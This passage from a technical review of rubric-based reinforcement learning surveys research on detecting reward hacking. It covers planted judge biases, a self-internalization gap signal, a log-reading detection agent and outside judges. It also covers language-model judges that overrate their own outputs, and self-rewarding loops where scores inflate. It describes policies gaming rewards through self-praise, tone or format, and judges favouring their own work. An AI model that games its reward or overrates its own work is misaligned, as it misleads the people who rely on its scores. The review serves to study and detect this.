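A false credit raises the training reward by as much as a deserved one, so the reward goes up whether or not the responses are improving. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, including the two with a strong judge, the training judge's reward peaked at the last checkpoint or the one before it. Comparing rewards between runs doesn't reveal gaming either. In *Rubric Dropout*, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy trained without dropout had a slightly higher training reward late in the run than the one trained with 50% dropout (98.0 compared with 97.6) but a lower reference score.

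Testing on held-out prompts won't reveal gaming if the training judge scores them. In both studies, the weak training judge's score kept rising on prompts the policy had not trained on. A team needs a signal that doesn't depend on the training judge's verdicts.

### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues found one such signal in the policy's own probabilities. It relies on a model usually doing much better when it can read the rubric. On medical questions, the reference panel gave their untrained 7-billion-parameter policy a reward of 0.75 with the rubric in its prompt and 0.25 without it. The policy can therefore already write responses that meet most of the criteria, and training is supposed to teach it to do so without seeing them. Training with the weak judge never raised the reward without the rubric above 0.38.

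To measure progress towards this, the policy writes ten responses to each of 300 test prompts with the rubric in its prompt. The same policy then computes how probable each response is with the rubric and without it. The self-internalization gap is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\Big[\ell^{\mathrm{prompt}}(o_{ij}) - \ell^{\mathrm{cond}}(o_{ij})\Big]$$

where $o_{ij}$ is response $j$ to prompt $i$, $N$ is the number of prompts and $K$ the number of responses to each. The term $\ell^{\mathrm{cond}}$ is the average log-probability per token with the rubric, and $\ell^{\mathrm{prompt}}$ is the same average without it. In words, the gap is how much less probable the rubric-guided responses become, per token, when the rubric is removed from the prompt.

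The gap is normally negative, and zero would mean that the policy writes the same way with or without the rubric. Suppose a response has an average log-probability of −0.5 per token with the rubric and −0.8 without it. The gap is then −0.3, so a typical token is about 0.74 times as probable without the rubric. The gap should move towards zero if the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing the rubric, but there is no obvious reason for it to keep closing if the policy learns phrases that merely fool the judge.

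In all four runs, the gap rose and fell with the panel's reward (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. The gap kept closing until the end of training with the strong judge, but with the weak judge it stopped closing partway through and then levelled off or widened. In medical runs with the weak judge and larger policies, the gap and the panel's reward both peaked at step 200 for the 14-billion-parameter model and peaked 75 steps apart for the 32-billion-parameter model.

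The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because two curves that both climb early in training will correlate strongly anyway. The peaks are better evidence, although the panel's reward was so flat near its maximum that their exact positions mean little. For the 7-billion-parameter medical policy with the weak judge, the panel's reward was 0.379 at both step 250 and step 350. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each configuration only once, and they located the peaks after training had finished. A team watching a live run would need a rule for deciding that the gap had peaked.

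They ruled out two other explanations for the closing gap. The rubric-guided responses were not getting worse, since the panel's reward for them stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. Response length alone doesn't explain it either, because medical responses grew more with the weak judge (to 4.1 times their original length) than with the strong one (to 2.8 times), yet the gap kept closing for longer with the strong judge.

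The method needs no judge. Each check requires 3,000 responses from the policy and a second pass to compute their probabilities without the rubric. The method's main weakness is that it measures only how well the policy has absorbed the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end, so a team relying on it would have continued training, even though judges that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model.

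### Planting a bias to date the onset

In an ordinary run, nobody knows exactly when gaming begins, so it is hard to tell whether a detector raised the alarm at the right time. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL to solve this. They add a known bias to an otherwise ordinary judge:

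$$J_{\mathrm{biased}} = J_{\mathrm{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b$$

Here $J_{\mathrm{unbiased}}$ is the clean judge's rubric score, from 0 to 1, and $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds the planted feature in the response and 0 otherwise. The constant $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus and was 0.5 in the main experiments. The policy trains on the total, but the researchers can see both parts.

They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for medicine, and planted one of four biases in each run. They dated the onset of gaming to the step where the bonus made up a noticeable part of the average reward and the planted feature was common among the highest-scoring responses. Because any cut-off is arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most frequent result.

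The policy gamed the reward in six of the eight settings. In the table, the number in brackets is an odds ratio, explained below.

| Planted bias | What earns the bonus | Onset, VerInstruct | Onset, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Wording such as "empower" or "feel free" | Step 116 (1.09) | Step 91 (0.91) |
| Tone | Kind or reassuring closing phrases | Not gamed | Step 68 (1.02) |
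| Self-praise | Claims that the answer is good | Step 478 (0.53) | Step 460 (0.57) |
| Format | A fixed structure, such as three labelled parts | Step 301 (0.86) | Not gamed |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy did not game the other two settings because it rarely produced the planted feature there, and so had little chance to discover the bonus.

Gaming harmed performance on the trained task. Training on the clean reward raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. General benchmarks do not always show this harm. The VerInstruct policy trained with the self-praise bonus fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on an instruction-following test, but its Arena-Hard score was 10.5, about the same as the untrained model's 10.3.

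### Why some biases are found sooner

The odds ratios measure how strongly a planted feature was associated with good answers in the first 60 steps, before any gaming began. Each is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a poor answer has it. A value of 1 means no association, and a value below 1 means the feature is more common in poor answers.

Wang and colleagues found that the policy discovered a bias sooner when the bias had a higher odds ratio. GRPO reinforces whole responses, so it also strengthens any habit that good answers happen to share. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so learning the task initially worked against self-praise.

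This explanation is reasonable, but six runs are weak evidence for it. Even the highest odds ratios are close to 1, so the early biases were roughly unrelated to quality rather than clearly associated with good answers. Within each dataset, biases with higher odds ratios always had earlier onsets, but this does not always hold across datasets. Wang and colleagues also say the pattern holds for other bonus sizes, but some of their figures contradict this. With a bonus of 1.0, the format bias on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the word bias on HealthBench (0.95 versus 0.87), yet its onset was much later (step 262 versus step 70).

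How fast a bias spreads matters more for monitoring. On HealthBench, the share of responses with the planted words rose from 20% at step 93 to 60% at step 111. The format bias spread much more slowly, perhaps because the format was difficult for Qwen3-4B. When asked for it directly, the model produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

CHERRL's biases are simpler than most real ones. Each gives a fixed bonus for one visible feature, whereas a real judge might overlook half of a medical criterion in ways that vary between prompts.

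### An agent that reads the training log

Wang and colleagues used the six gamed runs to test a detection agent, a language model with tools for searching the training log and running calculations on it. The agent has access to the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late responses, proposes a feature the policy might be exploiting, measures how common that feature is at different steps, and narrows down when it began to spread.

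The table compares the agent with Claude Code, a general coding assistant, running on the same Qwen3.5-plus model. It also includes a simple monitor that uses this model to read three examples of the policy's reasoning and answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The brackets show the range of onsets under different thresholds.

| Run | Reference onset | Detection agent | Claude Code | Simple monitor |
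|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 | 332 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 96 | No alert |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 91 | No alert |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 474 | No alert |

The detection agent was off by 20 steps on average and Claude Code by 33. Most of the agent's error came from the format run, where the bias spread gradually and the agent's answer was still within the range. The agent cost about five cents per run, compared with $1.56 for Claude Code with Claude Opus.

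These results show that the agent can identify when gaming occurred in runs where it is known to have happened. Wang and colleagues did not report how the agent performed on the two runs without gaming, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. The agent also had complete logs, including late responses it could use for comparison. During training, it would have to recognise a bias before it had fully spread.

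The agent was less reliable at identifying what the policy was exploiting. For example, it attributed the tone bias to padding answers with comments about the answers themselves. A developer who relied on that diagnosis might write a criterion against the wrong behaviour. Some of the agent's tools also look for known kinds of shortcut, so it may do worse on unfamiliar ones.

### Periodic checks with other judges

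A stronger judge that doesn't supply the reward can score a sample of responses at regular intervals. The reference judge in *Rubric Dropout* cost about 20 times as much as the training judge. *Rubric Dropout* looks for the two judges' scores moving in opposite directions rather than for a large gap between them. A judge that is always too generous by the same amount gives higher scores throughout, but that can't make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise. The reference judge's errors could still change as the policy's style changes, which would make the comparison misleading.

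The cost depends on how often a team checks. Suppose each training step scores 512 responses, as in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, and the stronger judge costs 20 times as much per response. Checking 300 responses every 20 steps would add about 59% to the judging bill, and every 50 steps about 23%. With verdicts on individual criteria, the team could also calculate the exploitation rate and see which criteria the training judge wrongly marks as met.

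The team then has to decide when a falling score justifies stopping. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose stopping a run after a set number of consecutive declines in an evaluation score and keeping the best checkpoint. They tested the rule on a simulated mix of healthy and reward-hacking runs, so its performance in real rubric training is unknown.

The number of consecutive declines a stopping rule requires can matter a lot, as the HealthBench scores that Mahmoud and colleagues recorded every 50 steps show. With the weak judge, the score peaked at 29.3% at step 200, then went to 29.1%, 28.2%, 28.5%, 28.0% and 27.7%. A rule requiring two consecutive declines would have stopped training at step 300. A rule requiring three would never have stopped it, because the score rose slightly at step 350.

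A stronger judge that uses the same rubric can't detect a loss of quality that the rubric doesn't cover. To detect such a loss, a team can ask judges who haven't seen the rubric to compare the current policy's responses with the untrained model's. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 do this throughout their four main runs. The trained policies kept winning on completeness, but their win rates for factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety fell below 50% in every run.

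One judge may be enough to detect a large decline. At the end of the medical run with the strong training judge, each of the three panel members preferred the untrained model, on 68% to 73% of prompts. But the two judges in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reached opposite conclusions about the science policy, so using at least two is safer. Each judge also needs to compare each pair of responses twice, once in each order, because judges can be influenced by which response comes first.

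These checks need to start early, because most of the loss in appropriateness in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* came within the first 50 steps.

### Human review

People can recognise a shortcut reliably once someone has described it to them. Five of the CHERRL researchers labelled the planted feature as absent, weak or dominant in 120 responses from four runs, without knowing which stage of training each response came from. All five agreed on 71% of the responses, and nearly all the disagreements were between neighbouring labels. But the researchers knew which feature to look for, so the exercise doesn't show that reviewers would notice an unfamiliar one.

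Two of the researchers also scored responses from 24 training steps against the rubrics. Their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The clean judge is therefore a reasonable reference for detecting a planted bonus of 0.5, but it might not detect a subtler problem.

Reviewers can save time by searching the way the detection agent did. Wang and colleagues recommend finding a suspicious feature in recent high-scoring responses, measuring how common it was at earlier checkpoints, and closely reading responses from around the point where it began to spread. An early version of the agent compared only the first and last checkpoints of the VerInstruct word run. It correctly reported gaming but dated the onset to step 631 instead of step 116.

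### What to monitor at each level of cost

The table gives the cost and measured performance of these signals, which are not the only ones a team could use.

| Signal | Extra cost | Measured performance | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length, variety and repeated phrases | Almost none | Not tested as an alarm | Whether a change is harmful |
| Self-internalization gap | 3,000 responses per check | Peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward in four runs | Qualities outside the rubric |
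| Log-reading agent | About $0.05 per run | 20 steps off on average in six gamed runs | Subtle gaming; false-alarm rate unknown |
| Stronger judge with the rubric | About 20 times the training judge's price per response | Showed declines that the training judge missed | Qualities outside the rubric |
| Judges without the rubric | Two comparisons per prompt for each judge | Showed declines despite rising rubric scores | Faults the judges don't notice or weigh differently |
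| Human review | Reviewers' time | All five agreed on 71% of labels for known features | Unfamiliar shortcuts |

None of these studies compared all the signals on the same training run, so any advice about combining them is inference. With almost no budget, a team could track response length and count phrases that are becoming more common in high-scoring responses. A drop in the variety of responses may also be a sign of gaming. In *Rubric Dropout*, the science policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its word choices are, averaged 0.295 late in training without dropout and 0.347 with it. But none of these signals has an established threshold, and medical responses became much longer under Mahmoud's strong judge while the panel's reward was still improving.

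A team with some spare computing power could add the self-internalization gap and run a log-reading agent every few dozen steps. The gap can show that progress on the rubric has stalled, and the agent can suggest what the policy is doing instead. Both need little enough compute to use often, and an alarm from either could trigger a more compute-intensive check.

If the budget allows only one kind of outside judging, comparisons without the rubric seem better for a team with a strong training judge, because over-crediting is the smaller problem for that team. For a team with a weak judge, a stronger judge using the same rubric would give more specific information about which verdicts to fix. Experts could then read the responses on which the two judges disagree most, instead of a random sample. Any team should also save checkpoints often, because it can recognise a peak only after the policy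 has passed it.

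## How accurately models judge their own outputs

A policy that could reliably judge its own responses would not need an outside judge. Written criteria might make this possible by limiting favouritism. Researchers have tested this mostly by looking for self-preference bias, a judge's tendency to overrate its own outputs more than those of unrelated models.

### Measuring the bias

A judge that passes many of its own failures may simply be lenient with every model. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, therefore use a ratio. Of all the criteria that model $G$'s responses fail, let $O(J, G)$ be the share that judge $J$ wrongly marks as met. The ratio is

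$$\mathrm{ratio}(J) = \frac{O(J, J)}{\frac{1}{|S_J|} \sum_{G \in S_J} O(J, G)}$$

where $S_J$ is the set of models from other families. A ratio of 1 means that the judge passes its own failures as often as those of unrelated models, and a ratio of 2 means that it does so twice as often.

In one experiment, programs written by GPT-5 failed 337 tests. When GPT-5 judged these programs, it wrongly marked 128 of the failed tests (38.0%) as passed. When it judged programs written by unrelated models, it made this mistake on an average of 1.88% of failed tests, so its error rate was about 20 times higher on its own programs.

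GPT-5 was also the most accurate of the 12 judges, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Its ratio is large because it hardly ever passed other models' failures. Its own programs also failed few tests, so the 128 false passes make up only 2.3% of its 5,685 verdicts on its own code and could raise its apparent pass rate by at most 2.3 percentage points.

Gemma 3 12B wrongly passed 60% of its own failed tests and 61% of other models'. Its ratio of 0.97 suggests no bias, but its 1,172 false passes could raise its apparent pass rate by up to 21 points, so it is much less trustworthy than GPT-5 as a judge of its own code.

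The ratio also has an upper limit. A judge that passes 96% of other models' failures can't have a ratio above 1/0.96, or about 1.04, even if it passes all of its own failures.

### Criteria that a program can check

Pombal and colleagues had their 12 judges assess one another's responses on two benchmarks where a program supplies the correct verdicts. IFEval has 541 prompts with simple instructions, such as avoiding commas. They also took 177 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and treated each test as a criterion, so a judge had to decide whether a program would pass that test. The table shows LiveCodeBench results for six of the judges.

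| Judge | Accuracy on all verdicts | Own failures wrongly passed | Unrelated models' failures wrongly passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 59.7% | 61.5% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.2 |

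Eight of the 12 judges had ratios significantly above 1, so objective criteria don't remove the bias. The third column is more relevant to self-assessment, and it shows that even the three most accurate judges in the table missed between a fifth and two fifths of their own failures.

The IFEval results are less clear. Eleven of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two significantly so. Most judges were nearly as lenient as possible. The responses met about 90% of the instructions, so a judge that passed everything would have been right about 90% of the time. Only GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B did better at their default settings, each with 91% accuracy, and GPT-5 still passed seven of its own 32 failures.

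More reasoning before each verdict did not reduce the bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% to 92%, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6. The uncertainty around these ratios is large. GPT-5's results hardly changed.

### Other formats and panels of judges

Pombal and colleagues also compared rubric judging with pairwise comparison of two responses and with direct rating, which gives each response a single score. They used IFEval and, because of the cost, only the nine open-weight judges. Self-preference was about as strong in direct rating as in rubric judging, but much stronger in pairwise comparison. Judges showed slightly more bias when they judged one criterion at a time than when they judged all the criteria in one call.

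The judges saw the same criteria in every format, and even the direct rating asked what fraction of them the response met, so this comparison doesn't show whether stating criteria reduces self-preference. The results therefore favour judging responses separately over comparing them, whether or not there is a rubric.

Panels of judges helped more. Pombal and colleagues took the majority vote of five judges from different model families. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio for GPT-5's programs fell from 20.2 with GPT-5 as the only judge to 4.2 with the panel. The ratio fell significantly for four of the five members, but none of the individual changes on IFEval was significant. Across nearly 2,500 possible panels, the members' accuracy mattered more than the number of model families they came from.

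GPT-5 has only one of the panel's five votes, so at least two judges from other families must also have passed each failure that the panel passed. GPT-5's bias toward its own outputs therefore can't fully explain its remaining ratio of 4.2. Other judges also missed its failures more often than those of unrelated models.

### Medical answers

Pombal and colleagues measured how far each judge's score for a model on HealthBench differed from the majority vote of five judges, after subtracting that judge's average leniency. Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9 points out of 100, and GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6. Errors of this size can change the order of leading models in a ranking.

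Five of the 12 judges underrated themselves relative to other models, though some only slightly, so the clear pattern of self-favouring that Pombal and colleagues describe holds only partly. Both Llama judges were also less likely to pass criteria that their own outputs had failed than criteria that other models' outputs had failed. However, a reference panel that includes a judge's own family may hide some of the judge's bias. When Pombal and colleagues excluded that family from the panel, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and GPT-OSS-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26.

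Self-preference was slightly stronger for HealthBench's negative criteria, which penalise faults. The extra effect increased the odds of an error by about 8%. It was larger for some topics, roughly doubling the odds for emergency referrals and global health. The estimate for communication was higher still but very uncertain. This is a drawback of having a policy check its own responses for faults, because absence criteria, which most rubrics lack, may be slightly more vulnerable to this bias.

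*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan et al., 2026) tested newer models on 620 questions from practising physicians. Eight models answered every question, and each then scored and ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. Because both ranks are for the same answer, a model doesn't appear biased just because its answer is good and it ranks it highly.

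Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The table shows three measures for four of the judges.

| Judge | Places above outside judges' average | Score above outside judges' average (0–5 scale) | Competing answers ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
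| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |

Different measures of how a model judges its own answers can give very different results. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than outside judges did, yet ranked them much higher than those judges did. A model that scores every answer strictly can do both. Qwen 3.5 122B rarely ranked its own answers above others, but outside judges ranked them even lower.

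Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers 0.97 places higher than outside judges did. This bias looks moderate, but the published averages imply that outside judges gave those answers an average rank of about 2.0, so the model could raise them by at most about one place. Ansari and colleagues infer from results like this that self-preference does not follow answer quality, but a measure based on ranks understates the bias of the best models because their answers have little room to rise.

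When the researchers removed the rubric for 100 of the questions, the average bias barely changed, at 1.26 places. They conclude that rubric design is not an effective way to control self-preference, but their test is too limited to support such a broad conclusion. Their rubric had five general scales, including accuracy and completeness, rather than specific criteria that a response meets or fails. They also told the judges that rankings did not have to follow the rubric scores. A ranking computed from verdicts on specific criteria might have been less biased.

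Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers either, so some judges may have been right about their own answers and the outside judges wrong.

### Labels that say who wrote a response

Hiding the author's name made little difference to the bias in the medical study. When Ansari and colleagues showed the names for 200 questions, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that labels explicitly telling a judge it is assessing its own work affect its ratings. To remove clues from writing style, they had each of ten models repeatedly choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 prewritten sentences. The same models then rated these selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence.

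Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. But the average difference was 0.003 points after adjusting for how good each model's selections were and how strict each judge was, and excluding two judges that barely varied their scores.

The judges were then told, sometimes falsely, that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The same selection scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own than when labelled as another model's. Who had really made it did not matter. Compared with no label, six judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as another model's. Other judges' scores changed in only one direction. GPT-5.5, for example, lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's.

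The effect also appeared on research proposals that the models had written, after another model had made their style more uniform. It was smaller for overall quality, at about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. It reversed for feasibility, where proposals labelled as the judge's own scored slightly lower.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. A model may not know that a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" refers to itself, but "your own selection" is unambiguous. The medical judges also ranked eight answers side by side, while Chae and colleagues had their judges score one item at a time. A developer who has a model judge its own responses can easily avoid saying who wrote them, but this is harder when the model reviews an answer it gave earlier in the same conversation.

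### Why judges favour their own outputs

Part of a model's apparent bias toward its own answers reflects their quality, because a strong model should rate its own answers above a weak model's. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by taking the win rate a judge gives its own responses and subtracting the win rate a panel of three other models gives them. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, preferred its own responses to Llama-3.1-70B's 52.3% of the time. The panel preferred them 54.5% of the time, so Qwen's slight preference for its own responses was not evidence of bias.

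By this measure, larger judges were much less biased. The figure was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B. But a tiny judge may get a high figure without favouring its own responses. If its responses should win 8% of comparisons but it chooses at random, it will pick them 50% of the time, and its measured bias will be 42 points.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this problem. They took questions on which the judge's own response was worse than another model's, and replaced the judge's response with an equally unsuccessful one from a third model. If the judge votes for the replacement just as often, its earlier votes reflected poor judgement rather than self-preference. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval.

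| Judge | Average probability of voting for its own worse response | Difference from the replacement, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7B | 37.6% | +4.9 |
| 14B | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3% | +11.9 |

The smallest judges were close to guessing and showed no self-preference. The larger ones made fewer mistakes, but more of those mistakes favoured their own responses. This reverses the conclusion that larger models are less biased, at least for this family. GPT-5 similarly combines high accuracy with a high ratio. Across all their experiments, Roytburg and colleagues found that about half of the self-preference cases remained statistically significant with this control.

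A second possible explanation is that judges recognise their own text. Pombal and colleagues asked the open-weight judges whether they had written each response. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 when judges recognised their own programs and 0.72 when they didn't. The difference was smaller on the other two benchmarks. This correlation may not be causal, since a model may also find the approach more convincing in the programs it recognises.

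Chen and colleagues instead had another model rewrite both responses in the same lively style. The bias of the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge then fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. Style therefore seems to contribute to the bias, but the judge may not be recognizing its own writing. A model that has learned to write in a certain style may rate that style highly, whoever uses it.

Shared blind spots are a third explanation. A model may make the same mistake about a problem when it judges a program as when it wrote the program. Recognition can't explain why GPT-OSS-120B passed GPT-5's failures even more often than its own (9.0 times the rate for unrelated models, compared with 6.0). The two models come from the same company and may share blind spots. GPT-5's mistakes are also harder to detect in general. About 65% of its failed tests were in cases that were difficult for the 12 judges, compared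 with 19% for Gemma 3 4B.

Difficulty doesn't explain everything, however. Pombal and colleagues repeated the analysis using only tests that both GPT-5's program and another strong model's program had failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own program as the other one, depending on the other model. Two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, and GPT-5's may have looked more plausible. But a gap that large probably also means that GPT-5 repeated its misunderstandings when judging or preferred its own code.

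The explanations call for different remedies. Restyling a response might reduce the effect of familiarity, and removing labels might reduce the effect of stated authorship. Neither would help a model notice an error that comes from its own misunderstanding. For that, it needs outside information, which it could get by running the code, consulting a source or asking a different model.

### Finding and correcting mistakes

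A model can also criticise and revise its own answer. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries, which helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. Larger models were generally better at critiquing their own summaries, even though the flaws in those summaries were harder to find. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that models can become less accurate on reasoning problems when they reconsider their answers without outside feedback.

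More recent open models still have this problem. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked 29 of them to revise their answers to three kinds of question without giving them new information. Accuracy fell for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no reading comprehension. It fell for 10 of 28 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and for 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal reasoning.

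Whether revising helps depends heavily on how often the model was right to begin with. If $a$ is the initial accuracy, $R$ the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and $H$ the share of right answers that it spoils, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1 - a)\,R - a\,H$$

Whether self-correction raises a model's accuracy depends partly on how accurate the model was to begin with. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ each corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The 8B model also changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose 25.5 points because it had started at only 17.4%. The 70B model started at 89.3% and lost 1.1 points, even though it changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. A model that is 95% accurate and corrects 35% of its mistakes will lose accuracy if it does this to more than about 1.8% of its right answers.

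The large gain is probably weak evidence of the smaller model's ability to find its own mistakes. In Bhattarai and colleagues' experiments, the same model scored 84.5% on GSM8K before training, so a first-attempt score of 17.4% suggests a problem with the set-up, such as unreadable or unfinished answers. A second attempt could fix those answers without any useful self-criticism.

In another run, OLMo-3-7B had to decide whether to keep or change each of its GSM8K answers. All 1,301 readable answers stayed the same, although 768 were wrong. The set-up kept 432 of the 1,301 by default, and the model explicitly chose to keep the other 869.

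Zhang tried five ways of asking 11 models to revise their BoolQ answers, and average accuracy fell with all five. The drop was smallest with a neutral request. When the instructions pushed the models to change their answers, the models lost more correct answers than they gained.

Revising only some answers can work better than revising all of them. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%. Accuracy rose to 86.0% when a separate classifier decided which answers to revise, using signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer. But on Corr2Cause, a similar classifier kept another model from revising any answers, when revision would have added more than 27 points. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because it is unclear from some of the records whether the classifiers were tested on entirely separate data.

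The mistakes that better models still make may also be harder to correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a study by Li in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger models did. That finding is consistent with the difficulty other judges had with GPT-5's failures.

None of Zhang's models had a rubric. A criterion could make a missing item easier to find by telling the model what to look for, but it helps only if the model can tell whether its response meets it. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were given a specific test each time they judged their own programs, and they still judged that the program passed in 38% and 30%, respectively, of the cases where it failed.

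## Training on scores a model gives itself

A model that misses many of its own mistakes can still be useful as an occasional check. Using its scores as the reward is riskier, because training then reinforces the mistakes it misses.

Suppose a model has learned that the usual dose of a drug is 50 mg when it is really 5 mg. It writes four answers, of which three give 50 mg and one gives 5 mg. When it grades them, it passes the three wrong answers and fails the right one. With rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, the GRPO advantages are +0.58 for each wrong answer and −1.73 for the right one, so the update makes the right answer less likely. Eventually all four answers give 50 mg and get the same reward. Every advantage is then zero, so the loop cannot correct the error.

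Judging errors that the writer and the judge share do more damage than random ones, which mostly slow learning down. GPT-5 tends to accept its own faulty programs as correct, which could cause this greater damage if GPT-5 supplied its own reward.

A developer can limit the problem by using a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge, which keeps the standard fixed. If the current policy judges instead, each update to the policy also changes the judge. Some developers also let the policy write the criteria, which means it can raise its score by writing criteria that are easier to meet.

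### The first self-rewarding models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the model being trained as its own judge. The model writes several responses to a prompt and scores them. The scores determine which responses are paired as preferred and rejected, and the model trains on these pairs with DPO. The updated model then repeats the process.

After three rounds of training, a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters ranked above Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard. A different model judges that benchmark, so the ranking doesn't depend only on the scores the Llama model gave itself. However, AlpacaEval tends to favour longer answers. Yuan and colleagues also report that the model became better at judging.

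That improvement may not last. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) measured how often the judge agreed with people over four rounds of self-rewarding training with a length control. Agreement was 63.0% after the first round, then 64.1%, 60.2% and 61.5%. The paper's method adds a third role, in which the model evaluates its judgements and trains on the results. With this method, agreement rose from 57.7% to 66.6% in the second round but fell to 63.0% by the fourth. Training the judging skill seems to have helped, but neither version kept improving.

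According to *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), the early methods worked mainly for instruction following and did poorly on mathematics.

### Essays that a model wrote and rated

A model can game its own scores even when nobody trains it. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a model act as both the author and the judge of an essay. They started with 23 personal essays people wrote for college applications. In each of five rounds per essay, the judge gave scores from 1 to 10 and written feedback, and the author revised the essay in response.

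Both roles used the same rubric, which covered conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, detail and style, followed by an overall score. The researchers also gave the rubric to 23 hired annotators with humanities backgrounds. Three annotators rated each essay, and no annotator saw two versions of the same essay. Since the humans and the model used identical criteria, any difference between their scores came from how they applied them.

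With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores started close to the human scores but rose far above them. In the last round, the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Both sets of scores kept rising only on Conventions, which covers grammar. On the other criteria, human scores levelled off after one revision or declined in the last few. Conventions is also the easiest of the four criteria to define, which fits rubric judging generally, where judges agree with people less on subjective criteria.

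Pan and colleagues let the author and the judge each see either one or three previous rounds of the exchange, which gave four combinations and 92 sequences of essays per model. The scores diverged when both roles saw the same history, and diverged more when both saw three rounds. When one saw more than the other, the gap was not statistically significant, but with only 23 essays in each combination, the study could easily have missed a real gap.

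GPT-4 showed a weaker effect. Its scores were still too high, but the human scores rose towards the end as well.

The researchers also asked the same model to score each essay without the earlier conversation. These scores stayed close to the human ones, so GPT-3.5 could judge the essays reasonably well but lost that ability during the exchange. People who use a model to revise its own work can start a new conversation for each judgement as a simple precaution. This offers less protection in training, because the policy's weights carry the influence of earlier rounds into every new conversation.

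### When the judge changes with the policy

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measured the harm from updating the judge along with the policy. They ran three rounds of self-rewarding training on safety prompts and used GPT-5 as the reference judge for both the answers and the model's scores.

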